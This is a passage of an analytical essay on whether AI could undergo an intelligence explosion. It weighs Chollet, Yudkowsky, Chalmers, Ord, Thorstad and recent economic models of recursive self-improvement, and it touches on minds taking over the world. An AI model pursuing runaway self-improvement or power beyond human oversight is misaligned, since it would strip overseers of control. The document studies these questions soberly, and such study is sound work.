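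Later studies looked at less rare achievements. *Who rises to the top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) tracked 320 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning before they were 13. By the age of 38, many held senior positions in business, law, medicine and science. *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel and colleagues, 2016) followed 259 equally gifted children to the age of 40, by which time 37 percent had doctorates and 9 percent held patents. Fewer than 2 percent of the general population earn a doctorate, according to Lubinski and Benbow (2021). They also sorted more than 2,300 people from the top 1 percent into four groups by ability, and concluded that the supposed threshold above which more ability makes no difference is an illusion.

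Some of this success must come from the families and schools of gifted children, and from the attention such programmes bring. Even so, the evidence is fairly consistent that more ability helps, at least as far up as anyone has measured. But it helps by improving a person's chance of a professorship or a senior job. People compete for these posts, so a small edge over rivals can win one, and the holder then relies on an institution that thousands of others built. The successes of gifted people are therefore only indirect evidence about whether a single mind could gain power over everyone else.

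### Chollet's argument from individuals

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the popular neural network library Keras, based an objection on this gap. In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that if a better brain were enough, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world, but in practice they do not. His explanation, which is close to Henrich's, is that most of our intelligence is outside our heads, in books, tools and other people, and that a person's surroundings limit what even an outstanding brain can do. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape", he wrote, and he expected a superhuman AI in a human body to achieve no more than a smart person does today.

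Yudkowsky began his answer with a remark by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had responded to Chollet by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. A few individuals have solved problems that defeated everyone else, but none of them came close to taking over the world, so these examples address only half of the objection.

The more important part of the reply is that humans are too alike to reveal much about smarter-than-human intelligence. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. Nor could it have contained complex new machinery, because complex abilities must be nearly universal in a species. If a mental ability needed ten genes working together, and each gene was present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, since ½ multiplied by itself ten times is 1/1,024. The full set would occur too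 rarely for natural selection to favour the individual genes. People therefore differ mainly in how well their shared machinery works. Yudkowsky added that the cleverest chimpanzee cannot build a rocket either, and that anyone who concluded from this that no primate could reach the Moon would have been wrong.

This reply shows that Chollet's argument is not a proof, since von Neumann could have achieved exactly what he did in a world where a mind a hundred times larger would achieve vastly more. But if differences between people are too small to tell us about minds beyond the human range, supporters of the argument cannot use the careers of gifted children to show that such minds would be powerful. They are left with the comparison with chimpanzees, which is uncertain, and whatever we can learn from machines.

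Chollet named two things that minds far above the human range should do if his opponents were right. AI systems came close to doing one of them in 2026, when they settled hundreds of mathematical problems that had defeated human experts. They have not done the other, which is to take over the world. That is no surprise if they are superior only in some subjects, but it means that an ability far beyond any living person's can exist for a while without giving whoever has it much power.

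### Where more intelligence helps little

Greater intelligence does not help with some problems. Chollet appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that our world, unlike an average of all possible worlds, is full of patterns, so a method that finds them does better than one that does not.

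He illustrated this with coin flips. Suppose that you know nothing about a coin's bias and have seen *M* heads and *N* tails. A rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that comes to 151/227, or about 67 percent. If the coin really lands heads 73 percent of the time, the rule will get close to the right figure within a couple of hundred flips. From then on, someone who knew the bias from the start has almost no advantage over someone using the rule. Both will bet on heads every time and be right 73 percent of the time, and no intelligence can do better in the long run. Extra intelligence helps only where there is a pattern that simpler minds have missed. If the flips repeat the sequence heads, tails, tails, for example, a person will soon notice and predict every flip, while Laplace's rule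 will settle on a one-third chance of heads and never improve.

Yudkowsky's answer to the theorem is right, but parts of the real world behave like the coin. Chaotic systems such as the weather follow definite laws, yet tiny errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If an error doubles every *d* days, a forecast stays useful for about *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days, where *e* is the starting error and *E* is the largest tolerable error. With a doubling time of two days, measurements ten times as accurate extend the forecast by less than a week, and measurements a thousand times as accurate by about 20 days. A smarter forecaster can build a better model and place instruments better, but it cannot deduce the temperature over the Pacific to ten decimal places.

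Nobody knows how much of human affairs is like this. The near tie between the best bots and professional forecasters may mean that both are approaching a limit on what anyone can foresee. In the same year, AI moved far ahead of people in mathematics, where the statement of a problem contains everything needed to solve it. But the bots may also have only just caught up with the forecasters, and may keep improving.

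Missing information sets a similar limit. If two theories fit all the existing data, no amount of thought will show which is true until someone makes a new observation. Much of the first step in Yudkowsky's story about protein folding has since happened. In 2020, DeepMind largely solved protein structure prediction with a system that learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century. Molecular nanotechnology did not follow within days. This does not refute Yudkowsky, because his imagined AI was far more capable than DeepMind's system, but it does show that impressive predictions can depend heavily on measurements made by other people.

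Yudkowsky accepts that any mind needs some data, but objects to the inference that it needs a lot. He is right that nobody has shown how much data a far better mind would need. People may learn inefficiently, missing most of what they could infer from their observations. If so, a superintelligence could learn a great deal from the data that already exist.

A smarter-than-human intelligence could also choose problems where these limits do not apply. For example, it could build a roof without being able to predict when it will rain. No one can deduce a random password, but a clever thief may persuade its owner to reveal it. Such workarounds exist only in some cases, and a rival who knows about one can sometimes block it.

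## The feedback cycle and when it accelerates

Most feedback cycles do not lead to runaway growth. Savings earn compound interest, yet bank balances grow slowly, and schools do not improve without limit even though good teachers train other good teachers. So even if smarter minds would help to build still smarter ones, how far and how fast intelligence would rise is an open question. The answer depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next and how long each round takes.

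### The chain-reaction condition

In his essay on the three schools, which MIRI (2007) published on its blog, Yudkowsky's condition for an intelligence explosion was that each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The average number triggered is the gain per cycle, *g*. If the first improvement counts as 1, the next round adds *g*, the one after it *g*², and so on. If *g* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *g*).

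With a gain per cycle of 0.5, each improvement produces another half as large, and the total approaches twice the first improvement. With a gain of 0.9, the total approaches 10 times the first improvement, and with 0.99, 100 times. At exactly 1, every cycle adds as much as the first, so the total grows steadily for as long as the cycles continue. Above 1, each cycle adds more than the last, so the total grows at an increasing rate, without limit.

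A feedback cycle that dies out can still have a large effect. Suppose a new AI tool makes researchers 20 percent more productive. With a gain of 0.9 per round, the later improvements would eventually bring the increase to 200 percent, tripling their productivity. A gain above 1 does not guarantee speed, because Yudkowsky's condition leaves out how long each round takes. With a gain of 1.1 and a year for each round, the improvements would grow by 10 percent a year.

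In his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942, to illustrate why the length of a cycle matters. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The neutron level doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The level rose that slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge late, from fission products that take time to break down. Without these late neutrons, each neutron would have led to only 0.9946 new ones, and the reaction would have died away. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example shows that the same gain per cycle can be manageable or disastrous, depending on how long the cycle takes, though Yudkowsky did not claim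 that minds behave like uranium.

The gain per cycle can also change over time. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this gain for AI development as χ*a*/σ. Here *a* is how strongly an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research. χ is the share of that boost that gets through testing and other bottlenecks into the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If *a* is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 1, the gain is 1.5 and improvements build on one another. If σ then rises to 2 because the easy discoveries have run out, the gain drops to 0.75 and the cycle fades.

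In Burtsev's model, more money or more researchers speed up progress without changing this ratio. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that a cycle sustains itself, and a cycle could cross the threshold before anyone noticed a change of pace. The cycle can also run through several organisations at once. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.6 further improvements at that company and 0.6 at its rival, which copies or adapts it. The cycle would die out at either company alone, but together they have a gain per cycle of 1.2. This would be an intelligence explosion without a leader, because neither company could sustain it after cutting the other off.

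### The growth equation

Economists usually treat growth as continuous instead of counting rounds. A common equation for the feedback cycle is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

where *A* is ability, *t* is time, *k* is a constant that sets the pace, and *r* measures how strongly present ability speeds up progress. Whenever ability doubles, the rate of progress is multiplied by 2ʳ.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes how growth depends on *r* in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If *r* is 0, ability has no effect on the pace of progress and grows linearly. If *r* is negative, progress slows as ability rises. If *r* is between 0 and 1, progress speeds up in absolute terms, but ability grows more slowly than any exponential. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and ability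 goes to infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and Ord calls this growth singular.

For example, start with an ability of 1 that is growing at 10 percent a year, so that *k* is 0.1.

| *r* | Ability after *t* years | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | (1 + *t*/20)² | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| 1 | e^(*t*/10) | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
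| 2 | 1/(1 − *t*/10) | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

In the last row the doubling times halve each time and add up to ten years, when the formula gives infinity.

The table shows how premises 3 and 4 of the argument differ. Premise 3 holds whenever *r* is above 0, because any gain in ability then speeds up the next. Premise 4 requires self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers. If acceleration means ever shorter doubling times, *r* has to be above 1. Yudkowsky's 2007 claims about users of brain-computer interfaces designing better ones could all be true with an *r* of one half, but each doubling would still take about 40 percent longer than the last.

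Ord uses a model by the economist Charles Jones to show where *r* might come from. Researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. Progress therefore rises with the number of researchers to the power λ, which is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find, which reduces the exponent of *A* by β. With a fixed number of human researchers, *r* is 1 − β, so growth must be slower than exponential.

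*r* can exceed 1 if AI systems do the research. Let *A* measure how efficiently they use computers. Doubling *A* then also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run (a brain implant does not multiply researchers in this way), and *r* becomes 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.3 and progress accelerates. If β is 1, *r* is 0.7 and progress does not accelerate. So this version of premise 4 depends on whether λ exceeds β, which has to be measured. Ord points out that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with no gain in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter.

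The lack of an agreed scale for ability is a problem here too, because a claim that intelligence is accelerating means little until someone specifies the scale. Chess ratings, for instance, are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially on the underlying scale. The same progress has an *r* of 0 on the rating scale and 1 on the underlying one. The choice of scale matters less to whether ability would go to infinity by some date, because when a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm.

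### Chalmers's version of the argument

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. This timeline is far more cautious than most predictions of an intelligence explosion.

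Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a legal ban, or a machine's judgement that building its own successor was not in its interests. The qualification lets Chalmers discuss what a mind could build separately from what it would build. He thought a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention, was the most likely reason the explosion would not happen.

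The structure of intelligence itself might also present obstacles, which Chalmers doesn't count as defeaters. There might be a limit just above human intelligence, people might be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or the gains might shrink with each generation. To rule these out, Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one that built it, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold after 49 generations.

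Chalmers also described how the thesis could fail. A 10 percent gain in intelligence might lead to a gain of only 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Compounded, these gains total about 21 percent, however many generations follow. Yet every machine in the series is more intelligent than the one that designed it, as Good said it would be.

Chalmers found the thesis plausible, at least on an intuitive measure of intelligence. He noted that the computing pioneer Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person could not. This is weak support, partly because Turing built on other people's mathematics. The example suggests that a modest difference in ability can carry someone past a threshold, but it doesn't show that such differences will keep producing equal gains in each generation. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that philosophical defences such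 as Chalmers's rest on implausible assumptions about growth.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that nobody had focused on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined the series so that every step exceeds a minimum size. This answers the objection logically, but Chalmers acknowledged that critics can still doubt that steps of that size will keep coming.

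Chalmers also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In it, a superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. This argument has the same form as Good's, but nobody believes its conclusion. Chalmers suggested that the limited capacity of pupils' brains would bring diminishing returns. A teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has, while a designer of machines can replace the hardware and the whole design, which is a good reason to expect machine design to go further than teaching. This reason applies less to enhanced humans, and Chalmers thought that enhancement that kept a biological core would be at best the first stage of an explosion.

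Chalmers needs proportionality to hold only for one type of system, over enough generations to get from AI+ to AI++. He also concludes only that AI++ will exist, and gains of 10 percent at regular intervals would get there without any acceleration. To argue that it will happen soon, he added the assumption that the machines would run on hardware much faster than our brains.

### What human evolution suggests

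In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky treated the same problem as one of investment. A mind can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These yield more or better thinking, which it can invest again. "Returns on cognitive reinvestment" are the extra thinking ability each investment brings.

These returns could be tiny. Many problems require a search through a space of possibilities that grows exponentially, so *w* units of work might improve performance by only log *w*. A million units of work would then yield an improvement of about 13.8 units. Adding those to the original million would again yield about 13.8, because the logarithm hardly changes. Yudkowsky called this outcome an "intelligence fizzle".

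His main evidence against it is human evolution. If better brains were drastically harder to improve, natural selection should have needed far longer for each successive improvement. But the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from the earlier, smaller-brained *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Other species should also have nearly caught up with us, as they do in other kinds of competition. For example, millions of species are poisonous, and none is far ahead of the rest.

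He draws a subtler argument from brain size. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking brought little benefit, individuals who saved the energy would have done best, and brains would have shrunk. Instead, they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better brain design must therefore have made more brain tissue worth having, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

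Yudkowsky also used a standard result from genetics. A mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so in a population of *N*. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading and takes 768 generations. With a 0.3 percent advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the time rises to about 7,700 generations. If the benefit of each successive improvement had dwindled much, human brains could hardly have evolved in the time available.

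Together these arguments are strong evidence against a severe fizzle between the ape brain and ours, but weaker evidence about minds beyond the human range. Yudkowsky sees no reason why the difficulty of increasing intelligence should rise sharply just past our level, but Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, so the pressure for bigger brains seems to have weakened recently. Reproductive success is also an imperfect guide to intelligence because, as he conceded, someone only slightly smarter than the competition might win far more mates.

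Natural selection improved brains from outside, at a fairly constant pressure. Yudkowsky argues for an explosion on the grounds that a self-improving mind would supply that pressure itself, and each gain would make it better at finding the next. Suppose ability grows as the power *p* of the total effort so far, and effort builds up at a rate proportional to ability. The growth equation then has *r* = 2 − 1/*p*. If ability rises in proportion to effort, *p* and *r* are both 1, and growth is exponential. If ability rises only with the square root of effort, *r* is 0 and the feedback produces no acceleration. Doubling times shrink only if *p* is greater than 1, meaning that equal amounts of effort bring increasingly large gains.

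Yudkowsky thought that our ancestors' ability rose linearly over time or somewhat faster, but he accepted that any faster-than-linear rise might have come from stronger selection for intelligence, with returns only proportional to effort. On that reading, the evolutionary record supports exponential growth, and an explosion would require either a very quick cycle or engineers who get better returns than evolution did, both of which Yudkowsky expected. Engineers can plan ahead and evolution cannot, which is why wheels are common in machines and extremely rare in living things. He also expected an AI to prefer rewriting its own software or renting more computers to waiting for a new chip factory.

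### Rounds and generation time

The best-known model of an accelerating cycle comes from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and AI systems take over designing them. The first doubling takes two years. The AI designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after half a year, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. In Yudkowsky's version, the first doubling takes 18 months and the series ends after 36 months.

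The original model comes from Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would fall faster in proportion to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. His equations reach infinity in under 5, about 11 or over 21 years, depending on whether a year's budget would buy, at the starting price, machines equal to all, a tenth or a hundredth of the human computer science community, respectively. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought it very likely that, in the middle case, the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

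The example assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of work. When Yudkowsky put the problem to Kurzweil, Kurzweil suggested that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as their designers became smarter. Yudkowsky replied in the report that it would be a strange coincidence for the difficulty to jump just as AI took over the research. That is a fair point about a sudden jump, but Kurzweil's objection only needs the difficulty to keep rising as it already has. Ord notes that chip-making has required more and more researchers and money to keep up its pace.

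Ord is mainly interested in another of the growth equation's assumptions, that improvement is continuous and even the tiniest gain in ability immediately helps to produce the next. In reality, improvements come in rounds. Someone has to design and manufacture a better chip, or train and test a new model, before the gain can contribute to further research. Ord compares this with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because each louder sound takes that long to reach the microphone. Steps that short hardly matter, but a round of AI development can take months or years.

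The generation time, which is the time one round takes, makes a large difference. In the equation with *r* = 2, *k* = 1 and a starting ability of 1, continuous growth takes ability to infinity after one year. If each round instead takes a year and adds the square of current ability at the end, ability is 2 after the first year and 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 after the next four. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite in every year, because a finite number of rounds that each add a finite amount, however large, cannot add up to infinity.

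Reaching infinity in a finite time therefore requires infinitely many rounds in that time, so the generation times must shrink towards zero. They must also shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite, which Ord calls the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps. Solomonoff's series of 2, 1, ½ and so on meets this condition, but a series of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on does not. The rounds in the second series become as short as you like, and more than 12,000 of them fit into the first ten years, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many have taken place.

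The only other requirement is that the gains add up without limit, which they can do even while shrinking, as long as they don't shrink too fast. Ord proves that ability reaches infinity in finite time exactly when both conditions hold. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, ability stays finite even if every round multiplies it by 2 to the power of its present value. But adding 1/*n* to ability each round is enough to reach infinity if the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is only slightly less.

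Growth can be faster than exponential without meeting the Zeno condition. This happens when rounds have a fixed length and each brings a larger percentage gain than the last, as in the example with squares. It also happens when the percentage gain stays the same and rounds get shorter, but too slowly for their total length to be finite. The ordinary growth equation does not allow this intermediate case, because any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that some continuous models do allow it, such as d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, but only within a narrow range. He argues that we should expect it by default once rounds take time.

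Nobody in this debate seems to think that intelligence will become infinite. Ord's analysis is useful in practice because it draws attention to how short a generation can get. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software that organises its own work, take seconds. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes, because each affects only a small part of what makes AI better at research. He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

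A lower limit on generation time would prevent a singularity, but it might not be much comfort. In Solomonoff's series, the first five doublings take just under four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, computers then double in speed every month, and by the end of the fifth year they are about 260,000 times as fast as at the start.

Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Ability would first grow exponentially at the pace of human researchers. As AI took over more of the research, the time between generations would shorten and growth would become faster than exponential. Once that time could not get any shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a much faster rate, and then level off as ability approached some ceiling. The acceleration would therefore be temporary and come from the switch from human to machine researchers. How much it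 changed the world would depend on how short the time between generations became and how high the ceiling was.

Observers would also struggle to tell from early data which kind of growth was under way. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, it would look like the start of a singularity, but if that pattern continued, ability would follow roughly e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months, which never reaches infinity. Ord considers an *r* above 1, measured over some range, to be limited evidence for an explosion. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns that progress could be dangerous without accelerating, since a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of research every year.

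### The step that fails

A series of ever better machines would not necessarily amount to an intelligence explosion, so Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. The gains could shrink with each machine, as in Chalmers's example, and add up to very little. Even if the gains didn't shrink, each machine could take so long to build that nobody would call the series an explosion.

Good's argument needs a further premise. Over a long enough range above the human level, the proportional improvement from each generation to the next must not shrink, and generations must be short or become short. These conditions do not have to hold forever or produce a singularity. Whether they hold depends on how hard intelligence is to improve and how quickly people or machines can improve it, so the question has to be settled with evidence, separately for each technology.

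The length of a generation can matter as much as the size of the gains. If each generation improves on the last by 10 percent, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. That is 98 years if each generation takes two years, and about four years if each takes a month. If the first takes two years and each later one takes 5 percent less time than the one before, the increase takes about 37 years. Enhanced children would have to grow up first, so at 20 years a generation it would take almost a thousand years.

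## Diminishing returns and bottlenecks in AI research

Of the three technologies, only AI has a feedback cycle that already runs fast enough to measure. OpenAI had its model GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the later stages of a smaller model's training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people made fewer than 10% of the decisions about direction. It added that no AI yet designs its own successor without human help. AI therefore already speeds up AI research to some extent, as premise 3 requires. Premise 4, that the cycle is strong enough to accelerate, is much less certain.

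### Ideas get harder to find

Economists have a standard reason to expect the cycle to fade. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that research productivity, the progress made per unit of research effort, was falling across a range of industries. The usual example is computer chips, which kept doubling in density about every two years from 1971 to 2014. Thorstad notes that the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold over that period, so keeping up the pace took about 18 times as much effort.

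The same figures suggest that growth could become explosive if chips could do the research. Density doubled every two years for 43 years, or about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of density. This did not lead to explosive growth because better chips did not create more chip researchers, so companies had to hire people. But if AI systems did the research, and doubling density doubled their number, each doubling of effort would produce far more density than the next doubling required.

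Diminishing returns therefore stop the cycle only if doubling research effort brings less than one doubling of output. This restates the earlier condition on the growth equation, that λ must exceed β, in measurable terms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* presents falling research productivity as a serious problem for forecasts of explosive growth, but it also includes a reply by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that returns can diminish without preventing such growth if they do so slowly enough.

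Chips may be an unusually favourable case. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates for software, where output is measured by how much less computing power a program needs to do the same job.

| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
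| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI models on fixed tasks (Tadepalli's estimate) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are a little above 1, but only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Ideas in AI are clearly getting harder to find, but nobody can yet tell whether this is happening fast enough to stop the cycle.

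### Thorstad's five objections

The philosopher David Thorstad gives falling research productivity as one of five reasons to doubt what he calls the singularity hypothesis. This is the strong claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours.

He first argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim needs extraordinary evidence, and a past period of accelerating growth is not enough. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model of world population that reached infinity in 2026, but population growth slowed down. This is a fair warning against extending a curve without limit. It has less force against someone who expects AI to do several decades of research in a few years before progress slows.

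Thorstad argues that research productivity falls because the easy discoveries are made first, just as the easy fish are caught first in a pond that nobody restocks. He considers the reply that AI would be better at research than humans, and answers that the shortage of easy discoveries doesn't depend on who is looking for them. He is right, but AI could also increase the number of researchers far faster than human populations grow. The estimates in the table compare these two effects.

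His third objection is that a single bottleneck can limit the speed of a whole process. If nine-tenths of the process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole is only ten times faster. This is probably his most serious objection, because AI research needs physical computers and, for now, people. But the example still allows a tenfold speed-up, and a company can move staff and money to whatever is causing the delay.

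Thorstad also expects physical limits to slow progress. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser chips are likely to overheat, and new chip factories cost billions. These are good reasons to expect silicon chips to improve more slowly than they used to, but they don't show that intelligence is close to a limit. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so at least human-level intelligence is physically possible with a tiny fraction of the power a data centre uses.

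The last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He invites his opponents to name a measure on which performance grows exponentially.

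One candidate is the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Tadepalli reports that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. This only partly meets Thorstad's challenge, because companies' computing power also grew exponentially, and software accounts for only 46 percent of the growth in the estimate Tadepalli uses. It is also debatable whether an AI that can do tasks twice as long is twice as intelligent.

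Thorstad thinks that the hypothesis's main defenders have not overcome these objections. He replies that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is one observation from the very start of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed a computer either. Bostrom calculates how fast a system improves by dividing the effort put into improving it by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. He gives reasons to expect low recalcitrance, for example that the first computer emulation of a human brain might be easy to improve. Thorstad grants this but sees no reason why the easy improvements should last. Both replies are sound, but they show only that two arguments for sustained growth are weak, not that growth would stop.

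### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, divide the cycle into three links that researchers could measure separately. In their main model, acceleration is self-sustaining if

returns to research × AI's contribution to research effort × effect of better algorithms on ability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 percent change in another. The first is how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, as in the table above. The second is how much effective research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. The third is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. Their product is the gain per cycle, the further percentage improvement in algorithms that results from an initial improvement of 1 percent.

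For the first term, Cunningham and colleagues use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. For the third term, they measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests. A 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points, so the term is 6.5.

There is almost no evidence on the second term, so they calculate how large it would have to be. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

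The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that averages 9 percent per point, compounded. An average of 15 percent would have required about a tenfold increase.

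At 9 percent per point, the three terms multiply to about 0.56. A 10 percent improvement in algorithms then leads to a further gain of 5 or 6 percent. Each later gain is smaller, and the total approaches a little over twice the first improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. But these per-point figures are averages over a period when the effect was probably growing. If the fourfold total is right and productivity rose by only 10 percent over the first eight points, each of the last eight added more than 17 percent, which would already be above the threshold.

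The result is just as sensitive to the first term. The paper cites one estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the fourfold gain would pass it. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI said in July that its internal coding agents' share of research computing had grown 100-fold in six months.

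The paper offers another way to estimate the missing term. One more point on the index is worth roughly as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of an AI, and the term is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that pays for running AI systems. Even using 30 percent, about half of research spending would have to go to running AI systems for the term to reach the threshold. No company has published its share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. The cycle is probably not self-sustaining yet, though the margin is too small and the data too poor to rule out that it is.

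Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects to models that add up all research effort into one quantity, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model has two conditions. AI must take over research tasks quickly enough that the tasks left to people don't slow down the rest, and it must do more work with the same computing power so that a fixed number of computers can cover more and more tasks.

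Both returns have to exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The speed of efficiency gains was by far the largest source of uncertainty.

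His estimate of how quickly AI will take over research tasks may be too high. He derives it from METR's time horizon by assuming that an AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, so that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. But some short tasks need judgement that AI lacks, and progress on long programming tasks is weak evidence about such tasks. The model also leaves out the computing power that training and experiments need.

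### Computing power for experiments

Suppose an AI company gained a million automated researchers but no more computers for experiments. The researchers might soon lack the computing power to test their ideas, or they might choose their experiments so well that they needed far fewer. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which is more likely.

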